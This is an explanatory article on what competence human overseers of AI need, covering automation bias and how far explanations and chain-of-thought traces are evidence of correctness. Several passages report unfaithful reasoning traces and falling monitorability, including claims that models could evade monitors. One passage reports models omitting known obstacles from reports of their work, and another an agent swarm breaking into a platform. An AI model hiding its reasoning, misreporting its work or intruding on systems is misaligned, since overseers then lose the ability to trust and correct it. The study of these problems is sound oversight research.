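# Competence standards for people who oversee AI systems, and how to evaluate a system independently of its own explanations

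## Who oversees AI systems, and the missing definition of competence

Human oversight of an AI system means people watching what it does and stepping in when it goes wrong. Lawmakers have turned to it as a safeguard where software helps decide on a diagnosis, a job application or a court sentence, and some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, also require the overseers to be competent. It is much less clear what this competence consists of, or how an employer or regulator could find out whether someone has it. Work on the question comes from law, AI research and the psychology of automation, a field decades older than the Act.

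### The people around one brain scan

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a case like the following to show who does what in the oversight of an AI system. A radiologist opens a CT scan of a patient's head. Software has already analysed the images, flagged a suspected bleed inside the skull and moved the case up the worklist. Beside the flag, the radiologist sees a probability score, a coloured overlay on the suspect region and a draft report. She looks through the images herself, compares them with the patient's earlier scans and the clinical notes, and then signs, corrects or discards the draft.

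The flag and the draft report are the system's output. The score and the overlay are part of its explanation. An explanation is anything a system produces to account for its output, including a highlighted image region, a confidence score, stated reasons, the reasoning text a language model writes before it answers, or a system's report on its own work. The radiologist is the overseer, the person her organisation has assigned to monitor the system's operation or output and to intervene when needed.

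Patient movement, recent surgery or harmless calcium deposits can cause errors in software like this, and it may do worse on scans from an unfamiliar type of machine. Its explanations can also be wrong. Gaube and colleagues list overlays and confidence scores among the tools that should help a radiologist spot a wrong output, but also list misleading overlays and badly calibrated scores among the ways those tools can fail.

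In this example the radiologist is also the system's user. A user works with the system to get a task done, whereas an overseer looks for signs that the system is failing and must be able to set its output aside. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025), which examines how attackers could exploit oversight, treats the roles as separate, so that one person may use a system while another oversees it. Gaube and colleagues treat them as roles that one person can combine. Combining them can cause trouble. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a human resources manager who has to invite the best candidates and also correct unfair scores from the hiring software. These duties conflict if the only way to remedy unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable on paper.

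Developers build and retrain the system, and outside auditors examine whether it or the hospital meets some standard, but neither signs the report on this patient's scan. Engineers have long used "operator" for the person at the control panel, but in the EU AI Act it covers businesses and other bodies in the supply chain: providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system, so under the Act the hospital is an operator and the radiologist it employs is not. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the duty to assign suitable overseers falls on the deployer.

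### A working definition of oversight

A person can have a formal role in an AI system's decision process without providing oversight. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of human roles in running AI systems, gives the example of someone in such a role who does little more than rubber-stamp the output. Gaube and colleagues, who developed their framework from discussions at a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, try to define what is missing in such a case. They describe human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Under their definition, one or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is successful to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

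Gaube and colleagues argue for at least three layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, the radiologist corrects an output before it harms the patient. In the systemic layer, senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers track alert rates, clusters of discrepancies and drift in the model's performance over weeks, and they can restrict the software's use or have it retrained. In the compliance layer, overseers such as compliance officers, regulators and accreditation bodies enforce legal and contractual obligations. Developers and auditors can also be overseers if they hold one of these roles. So no single list of skills will fit every overseer. A radiologist may be excellent at reading scans but not know how to recognise a slow fall in accuracy for one group of patients, which can't be seen in any single case.

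Oversight can also succeed at three increasingly demanding levels. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits, and needs enough awareness of the situation to do so safely. In error detection, the person identifies inadequate behaviour by the system and decides whether to override it. Synergy requires appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, to the point where person and system together outperform either alone. An emergency doctor who could read a scan unaided if the software crashed would meet the demands of handover, but might still accept a plausible false alarm or overrule a correct alarm.

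The framework gives less guidance on how to choose and prepare overseers. Gaube and colleagues say that an organisation must explicitly designate its overseers and train them. Training can direct attention to the relevant cues and help people interpret them, and overseers increasingly need technical knowledge of how models behave and what kinds of error they make. The framework's documentation template has a field for the overseers' abilities. In the hiring example, the entry says that the hiring manager is trained in assessing applicants and in using the system. The template includes no standard for judging whether the training worked, and Gaube and colleagues present the question of who is qualified to oversee as one the field still has to answer.

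One of the four worked examples, automated insulin delivery, shows the difficulty. An algorithm adjusts a diabetic patient's insulin pump, and the overseers are mostly the patients themselves, sometimes helped by parents without medical education, so requiring a professional qualification would hardly suit them.

### Four conditions, and what training can supply

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be mitigating risk, and they identify four conditions a person must meet to achieve it. The overseer needs causal power, which is the ability to change the system or its effects. A stop button that does nothing gives her only the appearance of this power. She needs epistemic access, which is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including which risk is present and which action would reduce it. She also needs self-control, which is the ability to decide on an action and carry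 it out, and which exhaustion or extreme boredom can take away. Finally, she needs fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to do the job properly. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist overseer of a university admissions system who overrides it to mark down applicants of colour. This overseer lacks fitting intentions but might fully meet the other three conditions.

On this account, an overseer is effective if and only if all four conditions hold. The first three are also the conditions for moral responsibility, so the definition amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. "Effective" means effective enough for the setting, and Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much is enough.

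The paper explains why competence is not on its list of conditions for effective oversight. Roughly, a person is competent at a task if she knows what to do and is able to do it, which overlaps with conditions already on the list. Competence makes an overseer more likely to gain and keep epistemic access and self-control, and to use her causal power well. Without it she is unlikely to be effective, but it does not guarantee that she will be. A competent overseer whose override button is broken cannot mitigate anything, so a certificate of competence cannot by itself show that oversight works in a given hospital or control room.

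Sterz and colleagues hold that training could in principle contribute to all four conditions, but that domain expertise contributes only to causal power and epistemic access. Training alone does not fully meet any of the conditions, so the organisation or the system's designers have to supply the rest.

| Condition | What training can add | What must come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Practice in the actions that stop or correct the system | A working means of intervention and enough time to use it |
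| Epistemic access | Exposure to the system's errors, so that the overseer recognises them later | Legible inputs and outputs, and time to study them |
| Self-control | Earlier recognition of one's own lapses of attention | Rest, and a job that is not too dull to hold attention |
| Fitting intentions | A clear idea of what the role requires | Motivation, and freedom from conflicting duties |

Training appears to help most with epistemic access, where it can change what the overseer knows. These expectations rest more on reasoning than on measurement. Sterz and colleagues present their factors as examples and say that parts of the mapping still need considerable empirical research.

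### Automation bias, and work that erodes its own skills

A person can have the knowledge and still not use it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking, and it takes two forms. The radiologist may follow wrong advice, such as confirming a bleed where the software has mistaken a calcium deposit for blood, or she may miss a real bleed because the software did not flag it. According to Sterz and colleagues, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks when a system is reliable, and they learn to be careless if nothing bad happens for a while. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* cites a 2016 experiment with a simulated fire in which every participant followed a guide robot instead of taking a clearly marked safe route, even though the robot had malfunctioned earlier.

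In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the wider problem, using chemical plants and flight decks as examples. She argued that designers who regard human operators as unreliable automate as much as possible and leave them the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. The operators lose the easy parts of the job and are left to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

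Operators need skill to take over, because something is already wrong with the process and unusual action may be necessary. Yet manual skills deteriorate without use, so a once-experienced operator may be inexperienced at manual control after years of monitoring. People also retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they acquire it only through practice with feedback, so Bainbridge expected little from classroom instruction alone. She also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

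Monitoring is harder than it looks, for two reasons. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. This limit affects someone watching a quiet control panel more than a radiologist who reads one scan after another. The second difficulty affects both, because the owners installed the automatic system to do the job better than the operator, and then they ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. The operator cannot verify its decisions in real time and can at most judge whether they seem acceptable. If human judgment was inadequate for the job, it is unclear why the operator's should prevail. Bainbridge called this monitoring task impossible. She wrote that if people had to monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer would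 have to decide by methods and at a speed they could follow, even if that made it less efficient.

She concluded that the most successful automated systems, the ones that rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in operator training. Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, the training has to teach general problem-solving strategies as well as set responses.

Bainbridge supported the argument with studies of process control but did not test it on anything like present AI. Gaube and colleagues nonetheless see the same dilemma today, in which using AI can undermine the expertise needed to oversee it. They cite a 2025 observational study by Budzyń and colleagues, conducted across several medical centres, on the risk that endoscopists lose skill after working with AI in colonoscopy.

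### Rules that ask for competence without defining it

The AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". It provides no criteria for that competence, as the cognitive scientist Ikram Chraibi Kaadoud observes in *Metacognitive Readiness as a Missing Variable in AI Governance*. Companies therefore have to define it themselves. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) gives them a list of questions to work through, including what level of AI literacy an overseer needs. Regulators, in turn, have to judge from outside whether a company's oversight works. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties for failed oversight, notes that an outsider can observe that a company assigned someone and gave training, but calls such procedure "a poor proxy" for effective oversight.

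One possible definition of competence is the ability to evaluate a system independently of its own explanations. An overseer with this ability can test an output, or the whole system, without relying on the system's explanation being true. The worked examples of Gaube and colleagues all include such a test, although they do not single it out as a skill. The radiologist goes back to the images and earlier scans. Air traffic controllers compare the software's predictions with flight strips and reports from ground staff. The hiring manager looks at the audio quality of the recorded interview and can assess the applicant without the score. The diabetic patient can prick a finger to check the glucose reading. These examples are researchers' illustrations, not records of observed practice, but it is significant that four teams in such different fields each included a test of this kind.

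The rival view is that overseers need no separate skill, because expertise in the domain or general AI literacy is enough. This view has considerable merit. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the role typically goes either to domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, or to people trained to detect AI failures. A radiologist can check a system's output independently because her medical education enables her to read the scan herself. With general AI literacy, she would also know that a confidence score can be wrong. On this view, an employer who hires a good radiologist and sends her on a short course about AI has done enough.

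It is unclear whether experts use their expertise in this way when they oversee a machine. Faas and colleagues asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that graded student tests in their own subjects. The participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about using an understanding of the system's strengths and weaknesses to look for points it had awarded wrongly. These design workshops recorded how people experienced the task, so they cannot show that the second approach catches more errors. They do suggest that people can know how to grade without knowing where to look for errors in a machine's grading. Chraibi Kaadoud goes further and argues, without measuring it, that an experienced surgeon may be as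 vulnerable to automation bias as a novice when facing an opaque system without specific training. She proposes a related competence, the ability to monitor one's own thinking and notice when one is relying too much on the machine.

An overseer may be unable to check a system's output independently, a difficulty close to the one Bainbridge identified. Htin considers a tool that finds tumours from patterns of pixels that no human eye can see. A doctor told to verify its output by looking at the image cannot do so, whatever her expertise or training. Evidence from outside the system may still exist, such as a biopsy or the record of how its earlier findings turned out, but the overseer would have to know which evidence to ask for and have the time and authority to wait for it.

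## What a system's explanation is worth as evidence

An overseer who lacks the time or means to check an output directly may use the system's explanation as evidence about whether the output is right. The explanation can be poor evidence even if it is well written and accurately describes how the system works.

### Plausible, faithful and informative explanations

An explanation is plausible if the reader finds it convincing. It is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the output. It is informative about correctness if some feature of it appears more often with right outputs than with wrong ones, or vice versa.

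An explanation can have any one of these properties without the others. Suppose the software that flags bleeds on head scans has learned to flag scans from the machine in the emergency department, where most serious injuries arrive. For each scan it flags, it drafts a report in good radiological prose describing a bright crescent under the skull, whether or not the scan shows any blood. The report is plausible, but it is not faithful, because the software responded to which machine took the scan, and it is not informative, because false alarms come with the same description.

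A printout of every calculation in the software's neural network would be a completely faithful explanation, but no radiologist would find it convincing or be able to use it to tell a true alarm from a false one.

Suppose the draft reports are so garbled that nobody believes them, and they have nothing to do with how the software reached its result, but the hospital's records show that they run longer when the alarm is false. A report's length is then evidence about whether the alarm is false, even though its text is neither plausible nor faithful.

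A faithful explanation helps an overseer only if she can judge the reason it gives. If it showed that the software had responded to the machine, the radiologist would know to distrust the flag. But if it showed that the software had responded to a texture she cannot see, she would have a true account of the flag and still not know whether there was a bleed. A plausible explanation can also mislead an overseer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, warn that people may mistake polished style for reliability, because language models present fabricated facts in the same fluent and often confident language as true ones.

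### How far a convincing explanation should raise confidence

Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, and its explanations convince the overseer in 95% of the cases where the output is right and 80% of the cases where it is wrong. Out of 1,000 outputs, 900 are right and 100 are wrong, so she finds the explanation convincing for 855 right outputs and 80 wrong ones. Of those 935 outputs, about 91.4% are right. A convincing explanation should therefore raise her confidence in an output only slightly, from 90% to about 91.4%.

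Now suppose she has a check that 95% of right outputs pass, but only 10% of wrong ones do. Again 855 right outputs pass, but this time only 10 wrong ones do, so an output that passes is right about 98.8% of the time.

| Evidence | Right outputs that pass (of 900) | Wrong outputs that pass (of 100) | Chance of being right after a pass | Chance of being right after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation convinces the overseer | 855 | 80 | 91.4% | 69.2% |
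| Output passes the check | 855 | 10 | 98.8% | 33.3% |

The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which describes how evidence should change a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that the output is right divided by the chance that it is wrong:

odds after reading = odds before reading × (chance of being convinced if right ÷ chance of being convinced if wrong)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. The odds start at 9 to 1. The explanation has a ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19, which raises the odds to about 10.7 to 1. The check has a ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.10, or 9.5, which raises them to 85.5 to 1. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so an explanation is evidence of correctness only to the extent that it is more likely to convince when the output is right than when it is wrong.

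Better writing can make an explanation worthless as evidence. If a developer improves the prose until it convinces readers in 99% of the cases where the system is right and 99% of those where it is wrong, readers will feel surer but will have learned nothing about whether the system is right. The value of an explanation as evidence also depends on the reader. An experienced radiologist might be convinced in 95% of right cases but only 40% of wrong ones, and a convincing explanation would then raise her confidence from 90% to about 95.5%. This gives some support to the view that overseers need domain expertise, since the same text can be better evidence for an expert.

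In this example, an unconvincing explanation is stronger evidence than a convincing one. It lowers the chance that the output is right from 90% to about 69%, so an overseer has good reason to look harder at cases with unconvincing explanations. If she checked only those cases, she would still miss most of the errors, because 80 of the 100 wrong outputs come with convincing explanations.

She also gains little by asking the system to explain itself again. She can validly multiply likelihood ratios only if each piece of evidence adds information that the others lack. If the software has mistaken calcium for blood, the same mistake may well shape its overlay, its draft report and a second version of the report, so three convincing accounts may provide little more evidence than one.

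To find these rates, someone has to collect outputs already known to be correct or incorrect and count how often the explanations for each kind convinced people. The percentages above are invented, but experiments have measured rates of a similar kind.

### Whether a model's reasoning text reflects what produced its answer

Researchers have closely studied faithfulness in language models that write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer. This text is also output, and nothing guarantees that it is a complete record of how the model reached its answer, though it looks like one.

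Researchers often test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by planting a cause and checking whether the reasoning includes it. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful reasoning trace should mention it. The method works because the researchers know about the hint without relying on the model's account.

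Turpin and colleagues used an early version of this test in 2023. According to Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*, they added biasing features to the models' prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the answers or a suggestion from a supposed expert. These features systematically influenced the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

Developers have since used reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results, to teach what they call reasoning models to write long chains of thought. This seems to have made the text a more accurate record, though still not a dependable one. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, report that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence in 59% of the cases where the cue had influenced its answer, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without this training.

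Later in 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. According to Young, when a hint influenced the answer, the trace mentioned it only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones, so treating length as a sign of care would have misled a reader. The researchers also studied a model that learned during training to exploit hints more and more to earn its reward. Its traces mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

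Young ran the same kind of test on 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the wrong option that the hint suggested, and another language model judged whether the trace acknowledged the hint's influence. On average, the traces did so in 69.7% of cases, ranging from 39.7% for the least faithful model to 89.9% for the most faithful.

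The rate of acknowledgement in traces also varied with the kind of hint. It was 79.4% for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 53.9% for hints that cited a professor's opinion and 35.5% for hints about an answer the model had supposedly given before. This is a problem for oversight because users' opinions and previous answers are much more common in conversations than stolen answer keys.

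Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, nearly double the 39% in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements and that the model may have changed. A second method of scoring the same 10,276 cases raised the overall average from 69.7% to 82.6%. These percentages depend on how they are measured as well as on the model, so an organisation could not take one from a paper and use it as the likelihood ratio for its own system.

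Many users see only the final answer, which may leave out even what the reasoning contains. Young searched for keywords related to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only about 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but a keyword search cannot establish that, since a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Whatever the cause, an overseer who reads only the answer does not see what was left out.

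Hints in exam questions also differ from the information an AI agent meets at work, where it may read a user's emails or notes through a software tool. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, tested 15 models in conditions closer to an agent's work. In one scenario, a county board is about to vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model receives signs of the user's political leaning. The researchers varied whether these signs came in the user's message or through a tool, and whether the model was told the leaning outright or had to infer it from raw material such as a browsing history. They then checked whether the model sided with the user and whether its trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

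They combined the results into the rate of unverbalised adoption, which is the share of cases where the answer follows the preference without any record of that decision:

unverbalised adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those answers whose trace records the decision)

If half of the answers follow the preference and 60% of those have a trace that doesn't record the decision, the rate is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. This rate was higher on all 15 models when the preference came through a tool than when it came in the user's message. Telling a model that someone would monitor its reasoning did not reliably close the gap. The experiment measured what the traces recorded, not whether the reasoning caused the answers. Still, the traces recorded least in the conditions that most resemble an agent searching through someone's files.

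### Reasoning text that is becoming harder to monitor

Developers also worry that reasoning text will reveal less as models improve. They use the term "monitorability" for, roughly, how well an observer can identify some aspect of a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. When OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its safety document reported a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI adds that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, a finding that comes largely from tests that instructed the models to do so.

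Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same network layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its computation before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that their main concern was that other companies would follow and take the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all.

Research by a team that includes OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggests that the problem extends beyond one architecture. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* examines how well a model solves problems without writing out any reasoning and how far it can control what its reasoning text looks like, both indirect signs of low monitorability. Better basic training and some changes in architecture improve the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text from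 other models can increase the second. The researchers call these measures imperfect, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

A decline of this kind would push the likelihood ratio of a clean trace towards 1. If a model can make an error or take a forbidden step without writing about it, a clean trace becomes almost as likely in bad cases as in good ones.

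A model's reports on its own work raise a similar difficulty. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that its later GPT-6.2 models performed much like Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. When such a report mentions no obstacles, an overseer has weaker grounds for thinking there were none.

### What explanations do to the people who read them

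Faithfulness is a property of the system, but the likelihood ratio also depends on how the reader responds. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this response in 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online. They judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, for example by recognising the student's effort. In some conditions they saw only GPT-4's verdict, and in others the verdict came with written reasoning, highlighted phrases or both. The researchers selected the cases so that GPT-4 was right in 80% of them.

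Written reasoning reduced under-reliance (participants rejected fewer correct verdicts) but increased over-reliance (they accepted more incorrect ones). Neither kind of explanation significantly changed overall accuracy. Chen and colleagues contrast this with earlier work, including a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, in which people and AI together outperformed either alone. In the tutoring experiment, people with AI help did better than people without it, but they scored below the 80% they would have reached by accepting every verdict.

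The published averages can be converted into likelihood ratios, which Chen and colleagues did not calculate. In the table, "agreed" means that a participant gave the same verdict as the model, whether or not the participant had seen the model's verdict.

| What participants saw | Tutors: agreed when model was right / wrong | Ratio | Online recruits: agreed when model was right / wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
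| No AI verdict | 74.9% / 51.6% | 1.45 | 77.7% / 53.6% | 1.45 |
| Verdict only | 79.4% / 66.0% | 1.20 | 86.6% / 75.5% | 1.15 |
| Verdict and written reasoning | 84.4% / 75.0% | 1.13 | 88.5% / 79.7% | 1.11 |

Participants' agreement with the model was the strongest evidence that it was right when they had not seen its verdict. Their agreement was weaker evidence when they saw the verdict, and weaker still when they also saw the model's written reasoning. Among the tutors, the reasoning raised agreement with correct verdicts by 5 percentage points and with incorrect ones by 9. The estimates of evidence strength are rough because each participant saw only four incorrect verdicts in each condition, and nobody has tested whether the differences between the estimates could be due to chance. But the results suggest that an overseer should form her own judgment before seeing the system's if her agreement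 is to count as a check.

Tutors also took longer when the verdict came with written reasoning, about 10 seconds per case compared with 6 for the verdict alone. An organisation that adds explanations to help its overseers may therefore leave them less time for checking.

Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues (2022) had already tested whether people can recognise a bad explanation, which the tutoring experiment did not do. In *Painting the black box white*, 44 cardiologists and cardiology residents read electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Each reader received a diagnosis and a written explanation that appeared to come from an AI system, but a cardiologist had written the explanations and made 40% of them wrong or not fully relevant.

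The readers rated correct explanations slightly higher than wrong ones, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The better they thought the explanations were, the more often the system's advice changed their diagnosis. This link was clear for changes from a wrong diagnosis to a right one, but weaker and not statistically significant for changes from right to wrong. The results suggest that an overseer's impression of an explanation's quality is an unreliable guide to whether it is correct, though a sample of 44 readers and 20 cases could easily have missed a modest ability among cardiologists to spot bad explanations.

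Sometimes people accept an error because rejecting it is more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 participants to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The original table was on the same screen. Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the others also had to enter the right one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this experiment in its discussion of automation bias.

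Participants who had to enter a correction marked fewer figures as wrong and let more errors through. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not fall. It was 68%, against 66% in the other group, and the difference disappeared in a statistical model that adjusted for other factors. The extra work seems to have made people more willing to accept any figure, right or wrong. That is a serious problem where a missed error does more harm than a false alarm, as it often does in oversight.

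The participants saw no explanations, so the experiment cannot show what explanations do. But it does show that having independent evidence in view is not enough. With the source in front of them, people caught about 82% of the errors that involved misspelt or invented numbers, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules, because they often did not know what to look for.

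Results from online recruits may exaggerate the problem for professionals. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used domain experts on tasks that suited their work. Studies with experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias, perhaps because online recruits paid by the task have little reason to check carefully. The tutoring results only partly fit this pattern. Tutors accepted fewer wrong verdicts than the online recruits, but they also rejected more right ones and were less accurate overall.

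### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Some explanations do much better on the Bayesian criterion because they give the reader something to check. Suppose a system claims that 8,051 is not a prime number because it equals 83 × 97. Anyone can multiply the two numbers, and the result is strong evidence because if 8,051 were prime, no such factors would exist. This holds even if the system found the factors in some other way or its account is dishonest.

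Some explanations in ordinary work can be checked, at least in part. If a legal summary cites a paragraph of a judgment, a lawyer can read that paragraph. If the overlay on a head scan marks a small region, the radiologist can examine it and compare it with earlier scans. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue in a 2023 paper that explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making. Chen and colleagues cite that paper for the idea that building reasoning into the question itself, for instance by highlighting phrases, reduces mental effort and helps people assess an answer.

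This seems right when the check is easy and the reader does it. In the tutoring experiment, though, highlighting did not significantly reduce over-reliance, and tutors took almost twice as long with it as with the verdict alone. Highlighting may show which words the model relied on without making it easier to decide whether the praise was effective.

An explanation can draw attention away from an error. An overlay on a scan can help a reader recognize a false alarm that it marks, but it doesn't help them find a bleed that the software missed. A legal summary may accurately cite a real paragraph but omit the next one, which reverses the result. An overseer who checks only what the explanation points to will catch false statements more easily than omissions.

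Confidence scores meet the criterion in a different way. A score is well calibrated if outputs with a score of 90% are right 90% of the time. The reader then learns something from the score even if she doesn't know how the system produced it. But she needs records of past outcomes to know that the calibration holds for her patients and equipment.

### Reading reasoning traces for warning signs

Reasoning traces can be useful even when they are incomplete. Young describes an argument that a chain of thought need not mirror a model's internal computation perfectly, so long as it correlates with the behaviour overseers care about. A 2025 post from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, similarly argues that chains of thought may be highly informative despite being "unfaithful".

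In 2026, investigators examined how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led one of the inquiries, wrote that it would have been greatly hampered without reasoning transcripts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026). His team was reconstructing a known incident and could read the transcripts alongside other evidence. An overseer who has to decide whether anything is wrong has a harder task. Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called monitoring a system's reasoning valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

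Bayes' theorem can be used to estimate how strongly a trace indicates that a hint influenced an answer. Assume, for illustration, that hints influence 30% of a model's answers and that traces wrongly credit the hint in 5% of the answers it didn't influence. If traces acknowledge the hint in 69.7% of the answers it did influence, the average in Young's study, then an acknowledgment raises the chance that the hint influenced the answer from 30% to about 86%. When a trace doesn't acknowledge the hint, the chance falls to about 12%.

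At the 25% acknowledgement rate that Anthropic found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an acknowledgement still raises the chance of a problem from 30% to about 68%, while silence lowers it only to about 25%. So a warning sign in a trace can be strong evidence of a problem even when many problems leave no sign, but a clean trace is much weaker evidence that there is no problem. An overseer can reasonably investigate whenever the reasoning looks suspicious, but should not treat reasoning that looks fine as grounds for approving an output.

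A trace's value as evidence also depends on whether it adds anything to the rest of the record. Gema and colleagues tested how well two language models, acting as monitors, detected that an answer had adopted the user's preference, with and without access to the reasoning. Access helped the weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, whether the preference came from the user's message or through a tool. For the stronger monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, the researchers detected a benefit only when the preference came from the user's message.

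### Explanation quality as a stand-in for performance

*Explanation as Evaluation* (Groth, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) makes the more ambitious proposal of using explanations to evaluate whole systems. It starts from the problem that ordinary benchmarks are of little use when nobody knows the right answers yet, as with the outcome of a future legal appeal or a clinical trial still in progress. People judge complicated human work by its evidence and reasoning, and the paper suggests doing the same with AI. Assessors would score explanations on qualities such as soundness, coherence, clarity and persuasiveness, and the combined scores would serve as a measure of the system's performance.

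By the Bayesian criterion, the scores are useful only if explanations of right outputs tend to score higher than explanations of wrong ones. The paper's trial of the method could not test this, because all the explanations argued for the same claim, that an experimental dementia drug works better than the standard treatment. Language models wrote one set of explanations meant to be sound but unclear, and another meant to be clear and persuasive but unsound. Other language models then scored them, and in most cases their scores reflected the intended qualities.

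The trial also shows how much ratings depend on the assessor's perspective. One model gave the unsound explanation 4 out of 5 for persuasiveness when acting as a lay reader, but 1 from its default perspective. A persuasiveness score comes close to measuring how often an explanation convinces people, but it doesn't measure how often the explanation convinces them when the output is wrong.

Soundness is a more promising measure because it includes whether the premises are true. To score it, an assessor has to look up the trial data or the statute and compare them with the explanation's claims. The evidence then comes from the data or the statute, and the explanation serves as a list of things to check. Checking them could still be valuable where nobody knows the right answer, since a false premise is a good reason to doubt a prediction. But true premises and coherent reasoning would not show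 that the prediction is right. Before relying on the scores, an organisation would have to compare them with outcomes as these became known.

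## Ways to check a system without relying on its account

A check is independent if its result does not depend on the system's account being true. Independent checks can take anywhere from seconds to months, and each one misses certain errors.

### Judging the case first

An overseer can reach her own answer before she sees the system's. She needs the same material as the system, in a form she can read. She records her answer, then compares it with the system's and re-examines any case where the two differ. This takes nearly as long as doing the work without the system, so an organisation may have time to do it only for a sample of cases or for the most serious ones.

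*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested this method and two milder ones, together known as cognitive forcing. The study analysed the answers of 199 people recruited online, who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. In some conditions, participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. In the forcing conditions, they had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing either.

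| Condition | Found the right ingredient, all questions | Found it when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled how often people answered correctly when the AI was wrong, without lowering overall accuracy. But it recovered less than half of the accuracy that people had lost because of the AI's bad advice. The three forcing methods did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than a short wait.

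People who have formed a judgment can still abandon it when an AI disagrees. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of 27 participants whose first answers sometimes differed from an AI's. The more confident they were in their own answer, the less likely they were to switch, even after the researchers accounted for whether the participant or the AI was right. Confidence can therefore lead people to keep their first answer whether or not it is correct.

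The method also fails if reviewers see the system's verdict before forming their own. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a breast screening programme in which radiologists could see in their worklist whether the AI had tagged an examination as normal before they opened it. A radiologist's opinion in that position cannot be certain to be independent of the AI's.

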